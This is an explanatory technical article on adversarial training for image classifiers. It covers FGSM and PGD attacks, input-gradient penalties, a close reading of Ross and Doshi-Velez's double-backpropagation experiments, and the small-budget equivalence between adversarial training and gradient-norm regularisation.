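# Adversarial training as smoothness regularisation: the Ross and Doshi-Velez argument and output stability under input shift

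## What are adversarial training, input gradients and smoothness?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, to inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model do badly. Researchers developed it as a defence because image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs can fail on copies with changes too small to see. Training on such copies makes these failures rarer, but the reason is less settled. One explanation is that it makes the model smooth, meaning that the outputs change slowly as the inputs change, by shrinking a derivative called the input gradient. If so, adversarial training might also help with inputs that differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera or bad weather.

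### One altered picture

The usual illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda". The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon". Its confidence was 57.7% for the panda and 99.3% for the gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). No input value changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, in a direction chosen to increase the model's error the most, so that the model gets it wrong.

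Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples mostly as the sum of many small changes. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of 100,000 input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights average 0.01 in size. Shifting every value by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. With more input values, the sum moves further, even though each value still changes by only 0.007. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why training on noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial examples. The error rate was still between 86% and 91% after training with random noise, but fell to 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

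### Two gradients, and how to measure them

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. The loss depends on both the weights and the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The gradient with respect to the weights describes how the loss changes as the weights change, with the data fixed, and ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The input gradient describes how the loss changes with each input value when the weights are fixed. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives in a network, computes both.

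A model with two inputs is enough to see the difference. Let its output be 3x₁ − 4x₂, so that its weights are (3, −4), and let the loss be half the squared difference between output and label. At the input (1, 0.5) with label 0, the output is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 0.5). The input gradient is (3, −4). (They match the input and the weights exactly only because the error happens to be 1.)

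A norm is a rule for measuring a vector's size. For the vector (3, −4), the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates and gives 7, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length and gives 5, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value and gives 4. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a chosen norm. Work on images mostly uses ℓ∞, under which every pixel may change by up to ε.

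The dual norm connects the size of the perturbation to the size of the gradient. The dual norm of a vector g is the largest inner product it can have with any vector u of norm at most one, which *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) writes as the supremum of ⟨g, u⟩ over ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm. For g = (3, −4), the best u under ℓ∞ is (1, −1), and the inner product is 7, the ℓ1 norm of g. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so the best u under ℓ2 is (0.6, −0.8), and the inner product is 5, the ℓ2 norm of g.

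### Attacking, and training against the attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, perturbs the input in a single step. It takes the sign of each coordinate of the input gradient, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the input. In the small model with ε = 0.1, the input (1, 0.5) becomes (1.1, 0.4) and the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.445. Because the model's output is linear in its input, no other perturbation that changes each coordinate by at most 0.1 raises the loss more. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, where the gradient may be very different even a short distance from the starting point.

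Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move a small distance along its sign.
3. Pull back any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value.
4. Repeat, with a fresh gradient each time.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. With θ for the weights, x for an input, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, adversarial training tries to solve

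min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the algorithm alternates between them. For each batch, it holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on the inputs, then holds the altered inputs fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier version used FGSM and averaged the loss on clean inputs with the loss on attacked ones.

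Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training depends on PGD getting close to it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it does not rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradients fail to find.

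### What "smooth" can mean

The Lipschitz constant of a function over a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change between two points there. For the small model's output, it is 7 everywhere when input change is measured in ℓ∞. For the loss, it varies by region. Within 0.1 of the point (1, 0.5), the loss's input gradient grows to as much as 1.7 times (3, −4), so its Lipschitz constant there is 11.9, although the dual norm of the gradient at the centre is only 7. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) applies a local version, with one of the two points fixed at x, to the model's class scores. For the loss here, the local version gives 9.45, the rise of 0.945 under FGSM divided by the budget of 0.1.

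Curvature is the rate at which the input gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and its eigenvalues give the rate along particular directions. For the small model's loss, the Hessian has rows (9, −12) and (−12, 16), and its eigenvalues are 25 and 0. Moving the input by 0.1 along (0.6, −0.8) lengthens the gradient from 5 to 7.5, while moving it at right angles, along (0.8, 0.6), leaves the gradient unchanged. Curvature also explains why the loss rose by 0.945 rather than by the 0.7 predicted from the gradient, which is 0.1 times its dual norm.

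With those terms in hand, "smooth" can mean at least three things.

A training penalty can directly shrink the input gradient at the data points, but it constrains the model only at those points. A small gradient can also make a vulnerable model look robust, a problem called gradient masking. When a network gives the correct class a probability near 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks toward zero, and computer rounding can make it exactly zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published defence that looked robust because almost every coordinate of its input gradient was zero, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the class scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, restored the gradients and exposed much of the weakness.

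A small gradient throughout a neighbourhood amounts to a small Lipschitz constant there. This guarantees that when the input moves within the neighbourhood, the output changes by at most that constant times the distance moved.

A function has *low curvature* when its gradient barely changes across the neighbourhood. It is then close to linear, but it can still be very steep. For example, the output 300x₁ − 400x₂ has no curvature but changes a hundred times as fast as the small model's. A function can also have a small slope and high curvature, such as 0.001 sin(100x), whose slope never exceeds 0.1 but whose curvature reaches 10.

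If the gradient is small at a data point and curvature is low around it, the gradient stays small throughout the neighbourhood, because low curvature means it changes little from point to point. Neither condition is enough alone. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM, which uses only the gradient at the data point, but 0.2% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. The gradients at the data points had therefore revealed only part of its vulnerability. After further training on adversarial examples, the same network was 61.0% accurate under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, and the Hessian's eigenvalues had fallen sharply.

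Researchers use "smoothness" for several different properties, so two papers that both find adversarial training "smooths" a network may be reporting different facts. Yang and colleagues measure local Lipschitz constants and call the property local smoothness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) defines smoothness as the average largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes gradient maps steadier under input noise but can make them less stable relative to the model's output, so steady predictions do not guarantee a smooth gradient.

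### Stable is not the same as right

A model that gives every input the same answer is perfectly smooth in all these senses but useless. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish a *robust* classifier, whose answer stays the same everywhere within the budget, from an *astute* one, whose answer is also correct.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) construct an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push a point into the neighbouring stripe, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it is less accurate on clean inputs but has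 a lower error under attack.

Classes in real image datasets are well separated compared with the perturbations usually considered. In CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), while a typical perturbation budget is 0.031. They proved that a classifier that is both stable and correct exists when classes are this well separated, though training may not find it. Their proof also shows why smoothness alone is not enough. Suppose a two-class model decides by the sign of a score. A slowly changing score can still change sign if it starts near zero. But if the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, and its Lipschitz constant within radius r is at most 1/r, the answer stays correct throughout that radius.

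### Testing a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against all attacks within that budget, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model (NIST, 2025) and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a different model and then tries them on the target. Transfer attacks are usually easier to withstand. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and 64% under transfer.

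Croce and Hein's AutoAttack has become a common minimum standard for evaluating robustness. It runs four attacks in a fixed configuration. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the class scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients, so masking gradients does not protect against it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two of more than 50 published models, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. Robustness figures from before 2020 that rely on FGSM alone deserve little weight.

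### The claim, and why it matters for unfamiliar inputs

The central claim is that adversarial training works, at least in large part, by penalising large input gradients. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a small enough perturbation budget ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. Training on attacked inputs should then have nearly the same effect as training on clean inputs with that quantity added to the loss. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested such a penalty as an alternative to adversarial training. The newest version of the theory, from Lunk and colleagues, concerns the gradient of the model's output instead of its loss. It covers two-layer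 networks as the budget shrinks to zero, and its exact link to adversarial training holds only for certain losses.

This argument does not depend on where the inputs come from, so it is also relevant outside security. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) notes that hospitals use different scanners and protocols, and that cars encounter weather and faulty sensors. If a model's output changes slowly in every direction, modest input shifts of this kind should not change it much. But training controls gradients near the training data, and the new inputs lie elsewhere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a large gap in gradient size between training and test images from the same dataset, and they suspect that away from the training set, networks' gradients return toward what they were before training.

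## What did Ross and Doshi-Velez argue, and what did they find?

In their 2018 AAAI paper, Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed a gradient penalty to use instead of adversarial training or together with it. They thought the two methods worked differently, although researchers often cite the paper for the idea that adversarial training works by smoothing a network.

### The penalty and its origin

For each training example, Ross and Doshi-Velez minimised

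H(y, ŷ) + λ ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖₂²

Here ŷ is the model's list of class probabilities, y is the correct label, and H is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The second term is the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, and λ sets its weight. For the small model with weights (3, −4), the squared norm was 25 at the point (1, 0.5), so λ = 0.01 would add 0.25 to a loss of 0.5. Doubling the gradient quadruples the penalty, so the penalty is disproportionately large at the steepest points.

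The idea long predates research on adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) tried to make a network read unfamiliar characters more accurately by adding a term to the training loss so that small changes in the input would change the output less. They called the method double backpropagation because it differentiates twice. The first backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The second computes how the size of that gradient depends on the weights, so that training can adjust the weights to shrink the gradient. Drucker and Le Cun used a squared-error loss, which Ross and Doshi-Velez replaced with cross-entropy. The inventors of defensive distillation, an earlier defence, had mentioned double backpropagation as another possible defence, but Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of nobody who had analysed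 how well it worked.

The penalty applies to the slope of the loss, which can be small where the slope of the output is large. In the small model, the input gradient is the error multiplied by (3, −4). If the correct label at (1, 0.5) were 1 instead of 0, the error and the penalty would both be zero, but the output would be as steep as before. The penalty has the same weakness for classifiers that are nearly certain of the right answer. The penalised networks don't seem to have kept their penalties small this way, since on MNIST they tended to give the classes they rejected higher probabilities than the other networks did. In his master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) warned that the penalty does not guarantee Lipschitz continuity everywhere.

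### Why smooth gradients might help

The penalty grew out of work on interpretability. Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier developed a method with Hughes in which experts mark the input features that a model should ignore, and training penalises the input gradient on those features only. If the experts mark every feature, the method is nearly the same as double backpropagation.

Input gradients matter for interpretability because they show which pixels a decision is most sensitive to. In ordinary networks they look like noise, so other researchers had developed methods such as SmoothGrad to clean them up. Ross and Doshi-Velez worried that a cleaned-up picture could hide real weaknesses, because attackers use the raw gradient. Perhaps the noise was a sign of a problem in the network that made it both hard to explain and easy to fool. They hypothesised that training a network to have smooth input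 gradients "with fewer extreme values" would help with both.

"Smooth" here partly describes how the gradient looks when displayed as an image. This visual smoothness differs from a small Lipschitz constant or low curvature, and the penalty doesn't target it directly because the penalty depends only on the gradient's size. Ross and Doshi-Velez derived no guarantee of robustness from the penalty. They wrote that they had no strong theoretical argument about how large input gradients should be, though it made intuitive sense to them that well-behaved gradients would go with resistance to small perturbations.

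### How they tested it

Ross and Doshi-Velez used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers, converted to greyscale) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They trained a small convolutional network on each, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They left larger networks to future work.

They compared the penalty with no defence and with two existing defences:

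- Defensive distillation trains a network twice, the second time on the first network's own probabilities. During training it divides the class scores by a "temperature", here 50, which makes the probabilities less extreme.
- Their adversarial training used FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 and averaged the loss on clean and attacked images. They computed each attack from the label that the network predicted, because a network can otherwise learn to read the true label off the perturbation.

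They also used three attacks: FGSM, the targeted gradient sign method (TGSM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). TGSM takes a step that makes a chosen wrong label more likely, for example a 4 when the image shows a 3. JSMA changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that raise the probability of the target label and lower the probabilities of the other labels.

They chose λ by training networks with a range of values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM examples from the validation set, provided it was still at least 97% as accurate on clean images. They therefore tuned the penalty for the kind of test on which it later did best, while using one fixed perturbation size for adversarial training. They also didn't compare the penalty with PGD training, so "adversarial training" in their results means the weaker, one-step kind.

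### Strong against transferred attacks, weaker against direct ones

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested each network on examples built against itself and against every other network. They reported the accuracies as curves, which show the ranking more clearly than the exact differences.

The penalised networks performed well against FGSM examples transferred from other networks on all three datasets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, the size it had trained on, but the penalty was generally better for larger ones. The penalised networks also performed well against TGSM examples transferred from other networks.

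White-box attacks were more of a problem, and Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable" to them. Ross reported in the thesis that, as the attack budget grew, penalised networks lost accuracy more slowly than undefended networks but faster than adversarially trained ones.

The examples built against penalised networks also fooled all the other networks about equally well. Ross took this as a sign that the penalty was doing something other than gradient masking. In an idealised masked network, the gradient is uninformative, so following it fools neither that network nor any other. The distilled networks came close to this. On MNIST and notMNIST, their gradients were so small that the computer usually rounded them to zero, and FGSM returned the images unchanged. Their apparent robustness disappeared when the examples came from a different network. A penalised network's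 gradient is small but informative, so an attacker who follows it far enough will fool other networks.

I think this is good evidence that the penalised gradients carry information.

 All three attacks rely on gradients, though, so the experiments could have missed nearby errors that gradients don't lead to.

On SVHN, Ross and Doshi-Velez also trained a network with both the penalty and adversarial training. This network was the most robust to white-box attacks and to examples transferred from ordinary networks. No network was robust to examples transferred from a penalised one.

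In their discussion, they concluded that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training". The results support this for transferred examples only. Ross narrowed the claim when he summed up the same experiments in the thesis. There the penalty slightly outperforms adversarial training against FGSM examples transferred from undefended networks, and does not improve white-box robustness quite as much. (The thesis introduction keeps the broader version.)

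### Costs and variants

The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it and distillation doubled it. Ross and Doshi-Velez thought the penalty's extra time was manageable, but they noted that penalised networks may need more batches to converge and that some software could not compute second derivatives for every operation.

The choice of λ also mattered. Too small a value left the gradients large and accuracy under FGSM low, while too large a value over-regularised the network. Ross found a related failure on a toy problem with two inputs. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training began to drive the gradient to zero in some places, usually near the edges of the training data.

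Ross also compared the squared ℓ2 penalty with an ℓ1 penalty, using a larger network on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 version tended to be more robust to FGSM, as one would expect because ℓ1 is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm that bounds the attack. A gradient penalty may therefore protect against FGSM better than the main experiments showed.

### The human study

Accuracy was a poor measure for some of the attacks. JSMA keeps changing pixels until it succeeds or reaches a limit, and against penalised networks it often produced images that actually looked like the target digit. If people also read an altered 0 as a 6, the network has hardly made a mistake by labelling it that way.

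Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 images that had fooled the networks, either MNIST digits altered by JSMA or SVHN digits altered by repeated TGSM steps. Without knowing the original label, participants gave the two labels they thought a reasonable classifier would be most likely to choose, or answered that no label was plausible.

| Participants' answers | Undefended network | Distilled network | Penalised network |
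|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person fooled | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: person fooled | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

"Person fooled" means the participant's first choice was the attacker's target. "Mistake reasonable" means the participant found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit. Counting unrecognisable images as reasonable mistakes is generous, because an attack that only makes an image unreadable also scores well.

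The differences favour the penalty, but the evidence is weak. For the share of unreasonable mistakes, the p-values comparing penalised with undefended networks were 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Unlike the networks in the main experiments, those in the study trained for only four epochs and used a penalty that measured how the input affects the model's overall certainty instead of its loss on the correct label.

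The study also left out adversarially trained networks. From looking at pictures of the gradients, Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that adversarial training does little to improve interpretability, but they noted that a larger study would have to check this. Later work on PGD training suggests otherwise. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, altered an image of a bird to make a PGD-trained network classify it as a ship, and the image gradually came to look like a ship. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured whether input gradients are larger along the edges in an image. The correlation was about 0.57 for both an adversarially trained network and a penalised one, compared with −0.44 for an ordinary network.

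### "They work for different reasons"

Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that adversarial training and gradient penalties "work for different reasons", and never argued that the two are equivalent. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did prove an equivalence for small perturbations, and remarked that the earlier paper makes "no connection to FGSM and adversarial augmentation".

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that combining adversarial training with double backpropagation gave more robustness than either alone. This is weak evidence that the methods differ, because if adversarial training were itself a gradient penalty, adding double backpropagation would still strengthen the total penalty. They also found that partly different sets of MNIST examples fooled the two kinds of network. This is slightly stronger evidence, but two penalties that measure the gradient in different norms might produce the same result.

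The sizes of the gradients are harder to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training works by shrinking the input gradient at the data points. In a plot that tracks the networks during training, adversarially trained networks have input gradients about as large as those of ordinary networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that these two kinds of network are more alike than either is to a penalised network.

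But this result comes from small networks and one-step training, which can leave gradients large. More recent adversarially trained networks have much smaller input gradients than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a newer type of network, the figures were 3,892 and 37. The 2018 plot is therefore evidence against the view that the adversarial training Ross and Doshi-Velez used acts as smoothness regularisation, but it provides little evidence about the stronger methods that followed.

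They also thought smoothness was unlikely to be "a panacea" for the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) The penalty expresses one assumption, that small changes to the input should not matter much, and their experiments tested it only with attacks, not with ordinary input shifts such as new cameras or bad weather. Elsewhere in the thesis, Ross reports better results on shifted data, but for the earlier method, in which annotations mark the features to ignore.

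### How the attribution shifted

Some later authors describe the paper accurately. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with proposing the squared ℓ2 penalty as a defence, and derive the link to adversarial training themselves. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) treats the penalty and a form of adversarial training that promotes smoothness as separate defences.

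The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the penalty under "Gradient regularization/masking", treating regularisation and masking as one category. A few months later, Ross explained in his thesis how the two differ. The survey also credits the combination of the penalty and adversarial training with robustness to JSMA, but Ross and Doshi-Velez tested JSMA only on undefended, distilled and penalised networks.

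Helland and VanHoudnos start from adversarial training, approximate it by a loss plus the norm of the input gradient, and then list Ross and Doshi-Velez among those who used the resulting formula. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the 2018 paper contains the derivation. The formula also differs slightly from theirs, since it leaves the norm unsquared. In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) present input gradient regularisation as an explicit way of smoothing gradients and FGSM training as an implicit one, but the 2018 plot showed the opposite for FGSM training.

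The smoothness reading has better sources. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues discussed the connection between gradient penalties and adversarial training in 2015 but did not compare the two in experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later proved the connection for small perturbations and ran the comparison.

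## When is adversarial training mathematically a smoothness penalty?

Adversarial training becomes equivalent to a gradient penalty as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, and the proof is short. Exact equivalences also exist for budgets of ordinary size, but each holds only for a certain kind of model or loss, and in some the penalty applies to something other than the input gradient.

### The first-order result

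Fix the weights and the label. Write L(x) for the loss at input x, g for the input gradient there and ‖g‖∗ for the dual norm of g. The attacker adds a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the loss is differentiable, the mean value theorem guarantees a point z on the straight line from x to x + δ where

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ⟨∇L(z), δ⟩.

The gradient at z is g plus whatever change there has been between x and z, so

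L(x + δ) = L(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩ + ⟨∇L(z) − g, δ⟩.

Every allowed δ is ε times a vector of norm at most one. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest possible value of ⟨g, δ⟩ is therefore ε‖g‖∗. The last term is at most ε·c(ε), where c(ε) is the largest change in the gradient within the budget, measured in the dual norm. Together these give

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) = L(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + R, with |R| ≤ ε·c(ε).

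If the gradient is continuous, c(ε) goes to zero along with ε, so the remainder R shrinks faster than the penalty. In the small model from the introduction, with output 3x₁ − 4x₂ and loss 0.5 at the point (1, 0.5), cutting an ℓ∞ budget from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the penalty by 10, from 0.7 to 0.07, and the remainder by 100, from 0.245 to 0.00245.

The best perturbation depends on the norm that limits the attacker. For the same model with ε = 0.1:

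| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Predicted rise, ε‖g‖∗ | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | 0.945 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.48 |

An attacker under an ℓ∞ constraint moves every coordinate, which is FGSM, while one under an ℓ1 constraint uses the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest slope.

Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, prove the same expansion for the average over a dataset. They assume that the average of ‖g‖∗ is finite and that the gradient is uniformly continuous, so one c(ε) works for every input. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, violate the second assumption because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. The expansion still holds at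 an input that is not exactly at one of these jumps, but it is guaranteed only for perturbation budgets too small to reach the nearest one.

Training also needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and the two methods agree to first order there too. A gradient penalty needs second derivatives, as in double backpropagation, while adversarial training needs only an ordinary weight gradient at x + δ, with δ held constant. Moving the input by δ changes that weight gradient by roughly δ times the same second derivatives, so adversarial training gets nearly the same effect without differentiating twice. In the small model, the weight gradient is (1, 0.5) at the clean input and (1.87, 0.68) at the FGSM input, while the weight gradient of the clean loss plus the penalty is (1.8, 0.75). Avoiding the second differentiation was useful at the time because, according to *Unifying Adversarial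 Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), earlier researchers who tried to penalise the gradient directly had trouble computing this derivative and used layer-by-layer approximations instead.

### Who found it

In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) replaced the loss in the min-max problem with its first-order expansion and solved for the perturbation that maximises it under any ℓp norm. The result is the clean loss plus ε times the dual norm of the input gradient, and they identified FGSM as the case p = ∞. They thought it unnatural that the ℓ1 penalty in this case treats some directions differently from others, and they used ℓ2 in most of their experiments. They also believed that theirs was the first general method for penalising the input gradient of a complex model, although Drucker and Le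 Cun had done so in 1991.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, reached the same expansion from robust optimisation, which seeks solutions that perform well under the worst data errors in a stated set. Their algorithm alternates between one step on the input to raise the linearised loss and one step on the weights to lower the loss. FGSM training is a special case. They spelled out the link to a gradient penalty only for the narrower case where the data lie on a curved surface and the attacker must stay on it. Training then shrinks the part of the input gradient along the surface.

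Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, credit the small-budget link to Finlay and Oberman, whose paper came several years after both of these. They also point out that every version of the expansion compares two objectives at the same weights, which does not establish that the weights that minimise one come close to minimising the other. The remainder R depends on the weights, and optimisation can lead to weights that make R large.

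### Mixing clean and attacked inputs

For Goodfellow and colleagues' version of adversarial training, which averages the clean loss and the attacked loss, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out the penalty in their Proposition 3. To first order the attacked loss is L + ε‖g‖∗, so the average is

½L + ½(L + ε‖g‖∗) = L + (ε/2)‖g‖∗.

If a fraction α of the loss comes from clean inputs, the penalty has weight (1 − α)ε, because the clean part contributes no penalty. An even mixture therefore gives a weight of ε/2 instead of ε. A network trained on an even mixture at ε = 0.3 has the same first-order penalty as one trained only on attacked inputs at ε = 0.15, although the remainders differ because the attacks still reach 0.3. Comparisons between published values of ε should account for α.

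Simon-Gabriel and colleagues draw two special cases from the proposition. FGSM training corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, and training on ℓ2 attacks to an ℓ2 penalty. They call the ℓ2 case double backpropagation, although they do not square the penalty as Drucker and Le Cun did.

### Where the square comes from

Ross and Doshi-Velez also squared the norm, so the derivation above does not quite produce their penalty. The squared version belongs to a different attacker, who has no fixed budget but pays for distance. Suppose that a perturbation δ costs ‖δ‖²/(4λ), and that the attacker maximises the rise in the loss minus this cost. To first order, the best perturbation of size r raises the loss by r‖g‖∗, so the attacker picks r to maximise

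r‖g‖∗ − r²/(4λ).

The derivative is zero at r = 2λ‖g‖∗. Putting that value back in gives

2λ‖g‖∗² − λ‖g‖∗² = λ‖g‖∗².

If a deduction for ℓ2 distance is subtracted from the attacker's gain, the net gain is exactly the term that Ross and Doshi-Velez added to the loss. In the small model with λ = 0.01, the attacker moves the input by 0.1 and gains 0.5. The deduction for that distance is 0.25, which leaves a net gain of 0.25, equal to the penalty there.

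This attacker moves further where the loss is steeper, so the two penalties treat large and small gradients differently. Suppose one network's gradients at two training points have norms 1 and 9, and another network's both have norm 5. The unsquared penalty is 10ε for both networks, but the squared penalty is 82λ for the first and 50λ for the second. Squaring therefore puts the most pressure on the largest gradients to shrink and very little on those that are already small, while an unsquared penalty puts equal pressure on all of them. The two pressures match only where ‖g‖∗ = ε/(2λ), so no single λ reproduces ordinary adversarial training across a whole dataset.

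The squared result also holds only to first order. If the attacker in the small model uses the true loss instead of its linear approximation, the best move is 0.2 and the net gain is 0.5, double the penalty. At λ = 0.02 or above, the loss grows at least as fast as the cost, so there is no best move because moving further always increases the net gain.

### Random noise gives a weaker penalty

Training on randomly perturbed inputs is also a form of smoothing. Bishop (1995) analysed it with the same kind of expansion in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. If the noise ξ has mean zero, then ⟨g, ξ⟩ averages to zero, so the first-order term that produces the whole adversarial penalty disappears. The remaining term is second-order and grows with the noise variance η².

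For squared-error loss, the remaining term has one part that depends on the squared slopes of the outputs and another that multiplies the outputs' second derivatives by the prediction error. Bishop showed that the part with second derivatives drops out at the minimum, to this order, if the network is flexible enough. The reason is that the best prediction for each input is the average of its labels, so the errors cancel. Training with small noise then amounts to adding

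½η² × (the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs).

Bishop's penalty applies to the slopes of the outputs and the adversarial penalty to the slope of the loss, but the larger difference between them is size. In the introduction's example of a weighted sum over 100,000 inputs, an attack of size 0.007 moved the sum by 7, while random shifts of ±0.007 typically move it by about 0.022. If the sum is the model's output and is off by 1, the attack raises the squared-error loss (with the usual factor of a half) by 31.5, while the noise raises it by an average of 0.00025.

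In linear regression the noise result needs no approximation. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) sets out this well-known case, in which additive noise on the inputs is exactly equivalent to ridge regression, a squared ℓ2 penalty on the weights. The adversarial counterpart is less tidy. When a linear model is off by an amount e, the attacker can always increase the error to |e| + ε‖w‖∗, so half the squared error becomes

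½e² + ε|e|‖w‖∗ + ½ε²‖w‖∗².

This is exact for every ε, but the middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the size of the error, so it is not a penalty on the weights alone.

### A linear classifier, and why this is not weight decay

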